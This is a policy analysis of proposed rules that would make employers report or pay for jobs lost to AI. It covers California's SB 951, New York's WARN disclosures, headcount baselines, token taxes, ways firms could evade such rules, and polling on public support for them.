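California has written one of the first legal definitions of a layoff caused by AI. The governor signed the law on 30 September, and it takes effect in 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). Employers already had to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site that employs at least 75. If AI or other automation causes the layoff "in whole or in substantial part", they will also have to report which jobs they are cutting, which tasks they will automate and what type of system will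 do the work.

New York's legislature passed a reporting bill in June with a broader test, covering jobs lost "in full or in part" because of AI. Suppose an insurer lays off 60 clerks mainly because sales have fallen, but AI made all 60 easier to do without. New York's wording would count all 60 jobs, while California's might count none. Neither measure charges firms for lost jobs, but if the charge were $10,000 a year per job, the difference in wording could cost the insurer $600,000 a year.

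### What employers report when a state asks

New York has tested whether employers will disclose automation's role in layoffs. Since March 2025, its mass-layoff notice form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none answered yes, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) names Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among them, although all three have discussed adopting AI tools.

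Employers across the country blamed AI for about 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025. If 5% of the companies in New York had blamed AI for their cuts, about eight would have ticked the box.

The form may be partly at fault. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the question as mandatory. But the state never amended the underlying law, and National Law Review points out that employers may think the question is optional. They may also be unsure whether AI has to be the only reason for a layoff or one of several. Companies also have no incentive to answer yes, since doing so risks bad publicity.

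Other attempts to measure AI's share of layoffs have produced very different answers. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) cites a Gallup poll of workers and figures from SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs. The table sets them beside New York's result and the Challenger count that Giella reports:

| Who gave the reason | What the figure measures | Share attributed to AI |
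|---|---|---|
| Employers filing notices in New York | Companies reporting automation as a factor | 0% |
| Laid-off workers polled by Gallup | Workers naming AI as the primary reason | 1% |
| Employers' announcements counted by Challenger, January–November 2026 | Announced job cuts | 21% |
| Layoffs tracked by SkillSyncer, up to July 2026 | Layoff events in which AI or automation was cited as a factor | 56% |

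These figures measure different things, so we shouldn't expect them to match. Still, the pattern fits companies' incentives. Investors may see a company that says it is replacing staff with AI as efficient, while the company gains nothing by telling a labour department the same thing.

A charge would give companies a much stronger reason not to say that AI caused their job cuts. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, told shareholders that AI was the reason for cutting its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. If each lost job had carried a charge of $10,000 a year, Block would have owed about $40 million a year based on that explanation.

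Even if a firm admits cutting jobs because of AI, an authority may not be able to calculate what it owes. Oracle reported that its workforce had fallen by about 21,000 in a year and that its use of AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". It did not say how many of the 21,000 jobs were lost to AI. At a charge of $10,000 for each job lost to AI, Oracle could have owed anything from very little to $210 million.

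Some companies may be exaggerating AI's role in ordinary layoffs to make them look like progress. In *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), Representative Steven Horsford accuses companies of using AI "as cover to push workers out". Charging employers for layoffs they attribute to AI would discourage this exaggeration, but giving the laid-off workers extra benefits would encourage it. MultiState reports that New Jersey's bill would give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. Workers would then want their employer to blame AI, and an employer that faced no charge would have little reason to refuse.

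### Bills that would require more reporting

New York's legislature has passed a reporting bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which the governor has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require every publicly traded company and every business with more than 50 employees to estimate each year how many people it had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many vacancies it had left unfilled. A business that failed to report could owe up to $500 a day, but the state would waive or reduce the penalty if the business corrected the failure within 90 days. The bill has no separate penalty for a wrong estimate, so a company might avoid a penalty by reporting zero.

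Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. According to Mondaq, public companies and federal agencies would report every quarter how many people they laid off, hired and retrained, and how many vacancies they left unfilled, in each case substantially because of AI. The Department of Labor would publish the results and could extend the requirement to some private companies. Horsford and two colleagues introduced a House version in June 2026. Congress has passed neither bill, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

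A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would back similar reports with penalties of up to $1 million per violation and let private individuals sue, according to CFO Dive. Penalties on that scale would probably get companies to file reports, but they would not help a company that can't tell how many jobs AI has eliminated. David Kertai of the think tank ITIF told National Law Review that employers' answers would be inconsistent because most AI tools make workers more productive rather than directly replacing them.

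In Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, the economist Anders Humlum suggests that governments could instead require AI companies to disclose how much each industry and type of firm uses their products. The companies already have this information, so collecting it would cost less than collecting estimates from thousands of employers. Humlum would still use employers' reports as an early sign of layoffs.

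Data on AI use can show its average effect on workers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. They compared workplaces that had adopted AI with those that had not, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. But a charge per displaced job depends on why a particular insurer dismissed a particular clerk, which an average can't establish.

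### How the authority sets the baseline

With a headcount floor, an authority would not have to establish whether automation caused a job loss, but it would need a starting number. American employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, so the authority could find out how many people a firm employed on almost any past date, though not how many it would employ today without AI.

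Suppose two insurers each had 100 clerks last year and have 80 now. One lost a fifth of its customers and automated nothing. The other kept all its customers and replaced 20 clerks with AI. Using a fixed baseline of 100, the authority would treat them the same and charge the first insurer for 20 jobs it did not automate.

The authority could adjust the baseline for revenue. The first insurer's baseline would fall to 80 and it would owe nothing, while the second would still owe for 20 jobs. But if the second insurer used its savings to cut prices by a fifth, its revenue would fall by a fifth too, and it would also owe nothing. Counting claims instead of revenue would solve this for insurers that handle similar claims, but law firms and software companies have no measure of output that simple.

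Adjusting for employment across the industry has a different weakness, because it hides job losses that all firms share. If every insurer replaced a fifth of its clerks with AI, the average number of clerks would fall by a fifth, and no insurer would appear to have lost more jobs than expected.

A simple baseline therefore charges some firms for ordinary bad luck, while a more accurate one gives firms more to manipulate. A temporary exemption for firms whose sales have collapsed might be a reasonable compromise, though it would let the second insurer avoid the rule if the authority looked only at revenue.

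### What counts as a new job

A job-matching rule also has to define the jobs that firms create in return. Payroll records show when a new person starts, but that person may be filling an existing job. An insurer with 200 staff that replaces the 30 who leave each year could report 30 hires without growing. Similarly, a port employer can staff a new crane by moving an operator from an old one, which adds no job. Counting only the net increase in staff prevents this.

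A firm can still achieve a net increase by hiring workers away from other employers. To limit this, the authority could count only people who had been out of work for, say, three months, and check this against the same payroll records. But firms would then have a reason to pass over someone who lost a job last week, and some people would stay unemployed longer to qualify.

No record shows whether a firm had planned to create a job anyway. The authority could require firms to grow faster than their industry before it counted any new jobs, but a firm that was already growing quickly would still get credit for jobs it had planned.

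### How the authority checks, and what it can charge

The measures that a rule could use differ in who keeps the records and what the records leave out:

| Measure | Where the records are | What they don't show | An easy way to distort them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Payroll and social security returns | Whether the work is real | Counting very short part-time jobs |
| Layoffs | Layoff notices and unemployment claims | The cause, and jobs left unfilled | Letting people leave without replacing them |
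| Tokens | Logs kept by AI and cloud companies | Whether anyone lost a job | Running a model in-house |
| AI revenue | Company accounts | How much of a bundled price is for AI | Including AI in another product |

Headcount is the easiest measure to check because employers already report it for other reasons, and workers left off the payroll may lose benefits and complain. It is also the closest to what a job obligation is meant to protect. Data on AI usage could help inspectors decide which firms to visit. For example, they would have reason to look closely at an insurer that reported no displacement while its AI spending rose tenfold and it lost half its clerks.

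The penalty has to reflect the chance of detection. Suppose a firm could save $10,000 by hiding a displaced job for a year, and inspectors found one hidden job in ten. The firm would profit from hiding jobs unless the total bill for each one found was more than $100,000. If the authority calculated the charge automatically from payroll records, it would rarely need to charge more than the original $10,000.

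The penalties in California's law and New Jersey's bill are much smaller. California's civil penalty is at most $500 a day, which comes to $30,000 over the 60-day notice period, or $600 a job for a layoff of 50 people. An employer that gives no notice can also owe back pay. New Jersey's bill would charge employers up to $3,000 for each worker laid off because of AI without 90 days' notice. By comparison, the insurer in the earlier example saved $45,000 a year on each clerk it replaced.

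A penalty of $100,000 per job would deter more firms, but it would also make honest mistakes very expensive. An employer that judged AI to be a minor factor in 60 layoffs could face a $6 million bill if an inspector disagreed. Employers could contest such judgments in court, so a charge based on the cause of layoffs would probably need many more lawyers and inspectors than one based on headcount.

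Collecting notices is cheap by comparison. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) estimated that an earlier, broader version of the law would cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. That budget would not pay for many investigations into why employers cut jobs.

### Whether tokens are easier to audit

A token tax avoids most of these questions because it applies whether or not anyone loses a job. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) rates token taxes as highly auditable and proposes checks in three stages. The cloud company that runs an AI model would compare its logs with the number of tokens the AI company reported. If it couldn't verify the number, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model had produced its output.

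They concede that the first two stages are still unsolved, so an authority today would need the most intrusive stage. An AI company could split the same text into tokens in more than one way and report the lowest count. It could also run a cheaper model than it claimed. Many models generate hidden tokens while reasoning, and an outside auditor can't see them.

These problems are serious for a fixed tax per token. Suppose the tax is $1 per million tokens and processing an insurance claim uses 200,000. The tax on the claim would be 20 cents, but it would fall to 10 cents if the AI company redesigned its system to split the same text into half as many tokens.

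A tax set as a percentage of the price is harder to manipulate in this way. If tokens cost $5 per million, the claim costs $1 and a 3% tax on it is three cents. If the AI company halved the number of tokens and doubled the price of each, both amounts would stay the same. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage, and Representative Casar's bill also taxes the value of tokens rather than their number.

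A percentage tax also works better than a fixed one when prices fall. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites the critic Dave Friedman's estimate that the price of a token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a price of $5 per million tokens would fall to 2.5 cents in a year, and a fixed tax of $1 per million would then be 40 times the price.

A percentage tax has to be calculated from a price, and companies can make the price of AI hard to find. If an office software suite costs $20 a month without AI and $30 with it, the AI is presumably worth $10. Once the company stops selling the cheaper version, an auditor can no longer make that comparison. Casar's alternative tax on AI revenue would help only if the authority could decide how much of the $30 was AI revenue.

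#### Models that firms run themselves

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays no AI company, so its use of the model has no price and no outside party records it. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their scheme and suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with ways to monitor how firms use them.

Such a register would have to cover very small installations. The AI agent in the earlier example used 2 billion tokens a year to do one clerk's work, which is only about 63 a second. One modern AI server can handle roughly 100 times that load, enough to do the work of 100 clerks, if most of the tokens are input rather than output. An insurer could therefore replace a whole department with equipment that fits in a cupboard. The authority would have to monitor ordinary office computing to detect this, which would clearly reduce privacy.

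Casar's bill would tax such a firm only if the model had reduced its workforce costs. An insurer could deny that it had, as easily as New York's employers left their box unticked.

#### Models from abroad

A tax on domestic AI companies alone would help their foreign competitors. Irwin and colleagues would charge the tax where the customer is, so a French or Chinese company selling to an American insurer would owe the same tax as an American one. European countries already collect value-added tax on imported digital services this way, often by making the business that buys the service declare the tax.

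The greater obstacle may be political. When European countries taxed the revenue of large digital companies, the United States threatened to retaliate with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as the EU did with its privacy law.

Even if an authority collected the tax, it might not capture much of the profit. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that imports its AI, most of the lasting gain goes to foreign owners as licence fees, which token taxes largely miss. Taxing those fees as they leave the country, or taxing digital revenue where companies earn it, works better in the model.

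Irwin and colleagues' version of a token tax would also do little about job losses. To avoid discouraging investment, they would tax only final consumers, so an insurer that bought AI to process claims would pay nothing. A tax on business use would apply to the insurer. Tokens may be a workable basis for raising money, but a regulator couldn't use them to tell whether a firm has met an obligation on jobs.

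### Changing the timing of job cuts

The simplest way around a headcount floor is to cut staff before the count. Suppose a law will require firms to keep 80% of the people they employ on 1 January 2028. An insurer with 1,000 claims handlers could lay off 200 in December 2027. Its floor would then be 640 instead of 800. New Jersey's tax credit has this weakness, because its baseline is normally the headcount on the day the law takes effect.

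Legislators can base the staffing floor on a date before they announced the bill, or on an average over several earlier years. This would penalize firms that have since shrunk for reasons unrelated to the bill. A retailer that cut jobs after losing half its customers in 2026 would begin 2028 in breach of a floor based on its 2025 staff.

If a rule covers only layoffs, firms can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. If 12% of an insurer's 100 clerks left each year and none were replaced, it would have 68 after three years without dismissing anyone. An employer that wanted to cut jobs faster could stay under California's threshold by laying off 49 people a month, or 588 in a year. Federal law limits that tactic by adding together smaller layoffs over 90 days.

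California's legislators considered making employers report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that they dropped this requirement and instead asked the state's employment department to report on AI and hiring by 2028. The definition they gave the department covers only a "permanent" end to hiring, so if a later law used that definition, an employer could avoid the law by calling a hiring freeze temporary.

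A headcount floor would stop firms from shrinking by not replacing people who leave, because an empty post lowers the count just as a dismissal does. But it would also make firms fill posts that had become unnecessary for reasons unrelated to AI. Lowering the floor by a few percent a year would give firms some room, but it would also let them automate that many jobs without penalty.

### Changing what counts as a job

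A firm can also satisfy a rule with jobs that cost little. Suppose it owes $10,000 for each worker it falls short. If any job counted, the firm could avoid each charge by hiring someone for five hours a week, which at $15 an hour would cost about $3,900 a year. If the rule counted a five-hour job as an eighth of a full-time one, the firm would need eight of them to avoid one charge. Those would cost about $31,000 a year, so the firm would rather pay the charge.

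Counting hours is fair to people who want part-time work, but most American states collect pay and not hours in their quarterly records. They would have to ask employers to report hours or estimate them from pay. An estimate would count one well-paid consultant as several ordinary workers unless the authority capped the hours estimated for each person.

Firms could still create full-time sham jobs, as the Gulf's experience with fictitious posts shows, but this would save money only if the levy were higher than the wage. At the rates in the American bills, such a job would cost more than it saved. With a levy of $50,000, the authority would need inspectors to check whether people were doing real work. Even an inspector might find it hard to tell when staff work from home and mostly approve an AI system's output.

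Relabelling existing jobs costs a firm less than hiring. An insurer could give 20 claims handlers the title of AI reviewer and report 20 new jobs, much as British employers turned existing staff into apprentices. Counting only net additions to the payroll would prevent this, but it would also deny credit to an insurer that had retrained those 20 people for different work. A separate allowance for retraining, like the one in Mississippi's bill, would restore the credit, but someone would have to check that the work had changed.

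Contractors are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer moves 100 clerks to a staffing agency before the baseline date and later replaces them with AI. When the insurer ends the contract, its own headcount does not change. The agency loses 100 posts, but it never used AI and can truthfully report that it lost a customer.

The authority could count agency staff and self-employed people who work mainly for one firm. American businesses already tell the tax authority about many of their payments to self-employed contractors, and those reports would give the enforcing authority a starting point. For agency staff, it would need to know how many hours each person worked for each customer. The rule would also discourage firms from using agencies for ordinary seasonal work.

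### Staying below the threshold

Most job obligations exempt small firms, which gives some firms a reason to stay small or appear small. A company with 120 staff could divide itself into three companies of 40, all below a threshold of 50. Counting the staff of all companies under the same owner together would stop this. California's law already treats a parent company as the employer at sites that its subsidiaries own and operate. But a wider definition of an owner would catch more small businesses. A family restaurant with 12 staff might count as part of a large firm because an investment fund had bought it.

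French firms with 50 or more employees must share profits with staff, give their works council more say and prepare a formal plan before making ten or more people redundant within a month. Many firms report exactly 49 employees, just below the threshold. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules cost a firm as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Given how slowly French wages adjust, they put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, mostly from productive firms that stay too small and people who are out of work as a result.

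François Gourio and Nicolas Roys reached a much lower figure in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (2014). In their model, a firm pays the main cost once, when it first reaches 50 employees, and that cost is roughly one worker's annual salary. Removing the rules would raise output per worker by just under 0.3%. The studies differ largely because they treat wages and unemployment differently, so the French evidence is stronger on whether firms respond to a threshold than on how much the rules cost the economy.

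In a 2022 study for the Institut des politiques publiques, a French research institute, Philippe Askenazy and colleagues found that many firms had understated their staff numbers. The cluster of firms at 49 staff was much smaller in payroll records than in tax returns. An authority that used payroll records could catch such firms, but not the Hungarian firms that actually stayed below 20 staff to avoid the disability levy.

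Since 2020, France has calculated staff numbers from social security records, and many of its rules now apply only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row. This gives growing firms time to adjust. For a rule on AI, five years would be a long exemption, since a firm could reorganise all its work in that time.

A gradual charge would reduce the incentive to stay at 49 without such a delay. Suppose a firm with at least 100 staff owes $50,000 for displacing ten jobs, and a smaller firm owes 2% of that amount for each employee above 50. Hiring a 51st person would then add $1,000 to the firm's charge instead of $50,000. The government would collect less from firms with between 50 and 100 staff, and each new employee in that range would still raise the charge slightly.

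### Moving the work to another company

An insurer could transfer its claims department to a subsidiary in the Philippines and let the subsidiary use AI. If the law charged only for automation, the insurer could truthfully report that it had moved the jobs. A headcount floor would count the lost domestic jobs whatever the reason, but it would also restrict all offshoring, including moves unrelated to AI. A foreign insurer selling directly to the same customers would still be exempt.

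The government could put a charge on services that foreign companies produce with AI, but nobody can tell from a processed claim whether a person or a machine handled it. The government would have to rely on the foreign supplier's word or put the charge on all imported claims processing. Charging for all of it would penalise suppliers that employ people, and their governments could retaliate.

The insurer could also buy the service from a domestic AI-native firm with three employees. A headcount floor would still prevent the insurer from freely dismissing its clerks. But a new insurer that used the same supplier from the start would have no clerks, and so a baseline close to zero, and it could take the old insurer's customers.

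To cover new firms, an authority could set a standard ratio of staff to revenue for each industry, much as the Saudi programme set quotas by industry and size. If insurers had averaged 20 employees for every $10 million of revenue before AI, an AI-native insurer with $10 million in revenue and three employees would be 17 short. At $10,000 for each missing worker, it would owe $170,000, or 1.7% of its revenue. The same standard would penalise an insurer that had always needed few people because it sold a small number of large policies to airlines. The authority could set separate standards for different kinds of insurance, but it would have to decide which one applied to each firm. Firms would then describe their business in whatever way required the fewest staff.

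## Would job obligations raise political support for AI?

More than half of Americans want the government to make sure that people who lose their jobs to AI can get new ones, and a similar share want technology companies to pay for the jobs AI eliminates. But someone could support a charge on firms that replace staff and still vote against a new data centre, so these views don't show that a job obligation would make people more willing to accept AI. The closest evidence on acceptance comes from foreign trade, where help for displaced workers seems to have made voters somewhat less hostile.

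### What Americans think AI will do to jobs

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 71% predicted that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52%, the same as in 2023, but among adults under 30 it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55%.

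Fewer people expect to lose their own jobs than expect job losses across the country. In an August Gallup survey cited by Roll Call, 27% worried that technology could make their job obsolete in the near future. People who fear more for the country than for themselves may judge a job obligation by the unemployment rate, even if the obligation protects their own job.

Between half and two thirds of Americans want AI to slow down, depending on how pollsters ask. In January, 59% told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In September, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported a poll in which half of voters said the same. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence had the support of 68% of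 voters, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people don't want to stop AI altogether. A job obligation would slow AI without banning it, which may be part of its appeal.

### Support for charges and guaranteed jobs

The most relevant questions come from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats. On 11 March 2026 it gave 6,594 people online a series of choices, which appear in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). The table shortens the wording:

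| Option closer to a job obligation | All | Trump voters | Main alternative | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should ensure there are new jobs for workers who lose theirs because of AI | 54% | 51% | The government should give people money directly | 17% |
| Tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates | 55% | 46% | Tech companies should profit as much as the free market allows | 24% |
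| The government should fund new jobs and basic benefits for displaced workers, even if that limits tech profits | 58% | 50% | The government should encourage innovation, even if that eliminates jobs | 20% |

Most of the remaining respondents were unsure, although 15% rejected both jobs and money in the first question because they wanted no government intervention.

None of these questions describes a rule that an ordinary employer would have to follow. A public works programme like the one in Casar's bill would satisfy the first question. The second combines a limit on profits with a charge for lost jobs, so respondents who wanted only one had no suitable answer. It also covers technology companies, not other employers such as an insurer that replaces its clerks. None of the questions mentions higher prices.

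A poll of about 2,500 working-class voters included a proposal closer to a charge on employers, which was to tax large companies that replace workers with AI and use the money for an unemployment fund. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 69% were in favour, the lowest support for any idea in the poll. Free training or education for displaced workers had 84% support, and making companies share AI's productivity gains with their staff had 79%.

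Support for these policies seems to survive some criticism. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes tests of 79 economic policies in which people read short arguments for and against each before choosing a side. Supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 of the policies, and those on training and the labour market did best. But respondents couldn't say they were undecided, and one sentence of criticism is much milder than a campaign by employers.

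Survey results also depend on which options people are given. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,000 people, who could choose as many policies as they liked. The most popular policy was taxing AI companies and paying everyone a dividend, which 39.9% chose. Free retraining was chosen by 37.3%, easier access to unemployment benefits by 36.3%, and a ban on AI by only 17.7%. The list did not include a rule requiring firms to keep or create jobs. People seem to prefer jobs to cash when they have to choose, but many like a payment that everyone receives.

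### What survey experiments have found

A survey experiment can test whether fear of automation causes people to want a policy, which an ordinary poll can't do. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information or questions and compare their answers.

For *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2021), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues surveyed 3,100 people in Spain's workforce in late 2018. They first asked a random third how new technology might affect their job prospects over the next five years. Others answered similar questions about trade or the environment, and some were not asked any such question. Everyone then said whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of technology at work.

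Spanish workers mostly liked technology. Among those who were not asked an earlier question, 66% wanted faster adoption and fewer than 5% wanted it slower. Thinking about technology made people who were likely to be pessimistic about it more willing to slow it down, but did not make them want higher unemployment benefits or more social spending.

The wording of the questions may have made this preference for slowing technology look stronger than it is. The question on unemployment benefits mentioned higher taxes, and the one on social spending included a trade-off between services and taxes, but the one on slowing technology mentioned no downside.

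Other experiments disagree about what frightened workers want:

- Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) carries a column by economists who found that fear of automation increased demand for taxes and redistribution. Workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation.
- Baobao Zhang ran three experiments and found that raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019).
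- Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects. It reduced their concern, but its effect on the policies they wanted depended on what they had believed before.
- Kuo, Manzano and Gallego (2023), in *Automation versus openness*, found that Spaniards became keener on preventing job losses when the cause was offshoring or foreign workers. Robots did not have a similar effect.

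The studies probably disagree partly because they asked different questions in different countries. Most of this research also predates AI that could do much office work, so Spanish enthusiasm in 2018 is weak evidence of attitudes now.

These experiments all present people with a threat and then measure which policies they want. To find out whether a job obligation makes AI more acceptable, researchers would need to present the obligation first and then measure how people react to AI. They could tell everyone that an insurer plans to use AI for its claims, and tell a random half that the law would require the insurer to keep 80% of its claims handlers. If that half objected less to the plan than the other half did, the rule would have increased acceptance.

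Campaigning for a job obligation could reduce support for AI, because politicians would have to remind people that AI threatens their jobs. Even the balanced question in Spain made pessimists more willing to slow technology down. Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its sample script promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, but it opens by predicting that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and it accuses opponents of working "for the bots". A message like that might help pass a job obligation while making AI less popular.

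### What the politics of trade suggests

Trade offers a closer test, because governments have long helped workers who lose their jobs to imports. *Government Spending and Public Support for Trade in the OECD* (2005), by Jude Hays, Sean Ehrlich and Clint Peinhardt, found that people in industries that competed with imports were more likely to oppose free trade, but that programmes protecting workers from the effects of imports increased support for it. Countries with generous programmes differ from others in many ways, so the programmes may not explain all of the difference in support.

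In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit found a similar pattern in American elections. Job losses caused by foreign competition reduced the vote for President George W. Bush between 2000 and 2004. The drop was smaller in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for special training and income support.

These programmes paid people after they lost their jobs and did not require firms to hire anyone. A job obligation might reassure people more, because it could keep them in work, or less, if firms evaded it. In Chaudoin and Mangini's (2021) theoretical model, limits on trade and payments to displaced workers are substitutes, so people who want more of one want less of the other. If the same held for AI, good protection for workers would reduce demand for a pause.

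### How dockworkers and voters have acted

The dockworkers' union had said it would accept no automation or semi-automation, but on 25 February 2025 its members ratified a contract that permits some new technology. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025) reports that union president Harold Daggett valued the deal at about $35 billion, nearly twice the previous one. Members were voting on a 62% raise and better health care as well as the rules on machines, so we can't tell from the result how much the staffing rules mattered.

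Daggett also told members that the contract gave "full protections against automation", while port employers emphasised that it would let them modernise. Both sides could support the deal because they described it differently. Members had voted for the contract as protection from automation rather than out of support for it, and the union later fought the new cranes in Virginia.

Americans voted directly on data centres on 3 November 2026, in 41 local measures across 10 states by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of them. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

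A job obligation would not address complaints about higher electricity costs. In one poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% of respondents named those costs as their biggest concern, and 21% named job losses.

Opposition to data centres can also grow without a change in people's view of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took part in both. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and among Republicans from 39% to 54%. The share who expected AI to harm the country did not rise.

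AI had less influence on the congressional elections held the same day. According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Transformer also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly and groups campaigning for AI safety did well. The Democrats' victory therefore gives legislators more room to regulate AI, but it wasn't a vote for job obligations.

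### Where companies, unions and politicians stand

*Bill Gates wants to tax robots* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Gates would tax robots and tokens to slow the replacement of workers a little and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. Gates accepts "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". When Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017, former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress".

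Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, favours taxes in general but not this one. Huang says AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, because productive companies grow and hire (Pringle, 2026, *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*). Nvidia would also lose sales if a tax reduced the use of AI.

AI companies don't all share that position. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has proposed a token tax. A small tax might reassure the public and cost the companies little, but supporting one means admitting that their products may destroy jobs. Gates told GeekWire that people inside AI companies who talk about the harms are warned that they are hurting public relations while their employers try to raise trillions of dollars.

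Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to lead the Allen Institute for AI, agrees with Gates about robots but not about tokens. He argues in GeekWire that a class of students with an AI tutor could use more tokens than a system that replaces a 40-person call centre. A token tax would therefore fall most heavily on some of the uses Gates wants to protect. Etzioni also opposes freezing headcount for people who have nowhere else to go, because it makes services more expensive. He would tax labour and machines equally and use the revenue to retrain workers and top up the pay of those who move to worse-paid jobs.

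Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy, prefers a shorter working week if AI does displace many people. He estimates that moving from five days to four could make up for AI replacing 20% of human work (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings*, 2026).

Unions have the clearest interest in a job obligation, because it gives them something to enforce. If fear of automation makes workers want to join a union, campaigning on the issue could also bring in members. But what unions demand depends on their bargaining power. The dockworkers won minimum staffing, while the presidents of two other unions have backed Senator Kelly's bill, which does not require hiring.

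Democrats have not agreed on a plan. Senator Elizabeth Warren joined Casar in proposing a tax on AI to pay for jobs. Senator Sanders would instead make large AI companies give the government half their shares to fund public services and payments to taxpayers. Roll Call reported in September that neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor.

Republican politicians have mostly supported narrower measures. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn want companies to report jobs lost to AI, but their proposals would not charge companies for each lost job. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has backed a bill to protect consumers from electricity price rises caused by data centres, according to Fortune (2026). Donald Trump took the dockworkers' side against port automation in December 2024. Republican voters may be willing to go further, since 46% of Trump voters in the Blue Rose survey wanted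 to make technology companies financially responsible for lost jobs, while 30% preferred to leave profits to the market.

The same conflict has appeared in South Korea, where Hyundai's union wants protection from humanoid robots, while the think tank ITIF wants larger subsidies for automation.

### How support could fail

Voters might turn against a job obligation if it made employers pay for work that nobody needed. American states once set minimum crews for trains, and some of these rules survived after diesel engines replaced steam engines and left firemen, who had tended the boilers, with little to do. Railway companies campaigned against the rules as a waste of money. Californians voted to loosen theirs in 1964, and voters in Washington state repealed their law on freight crews in 1966. Employers would have a similar argument if they had to hire people to review AI decisions and those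 people approved every decision without reading it.

Higher prices could also reduce support, but only if people noticed them. In the earlier insurance example, a clerk's work cost $6 per claim and an AI agent's cost $1.50, so a rule that kept clerks on every claim would cost a customer with one claim a year $4.50. Few people would notice that, but many would notice the cost of keeping staff in a service that is mostly labour, such as home care. Opposition to a visible cost can be strong. In the poll that RealClearPolling describes, only 12% would support a data centre that added $50 a month to energy prices.

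Young people might see little benefit from a rule that protects existing staff. Etzioni cites Stanford research which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Gupta disputes that AI is shutting out the young, noting that the share of American job postings aimed at recent graduates rose from 11.7% in late 2022 to 12.6% in late 2025. Both could be right, because Gupta's figures cover all occupations.

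If Etzioni is right, a charge on layoffs would do nothing for young people whom firms never hire. Concern about AI has grown fastest among adults under 30, so the charge would miss many of the people who most need persuading. A headcount floor would help them more because it also covers jobs left unfilled.

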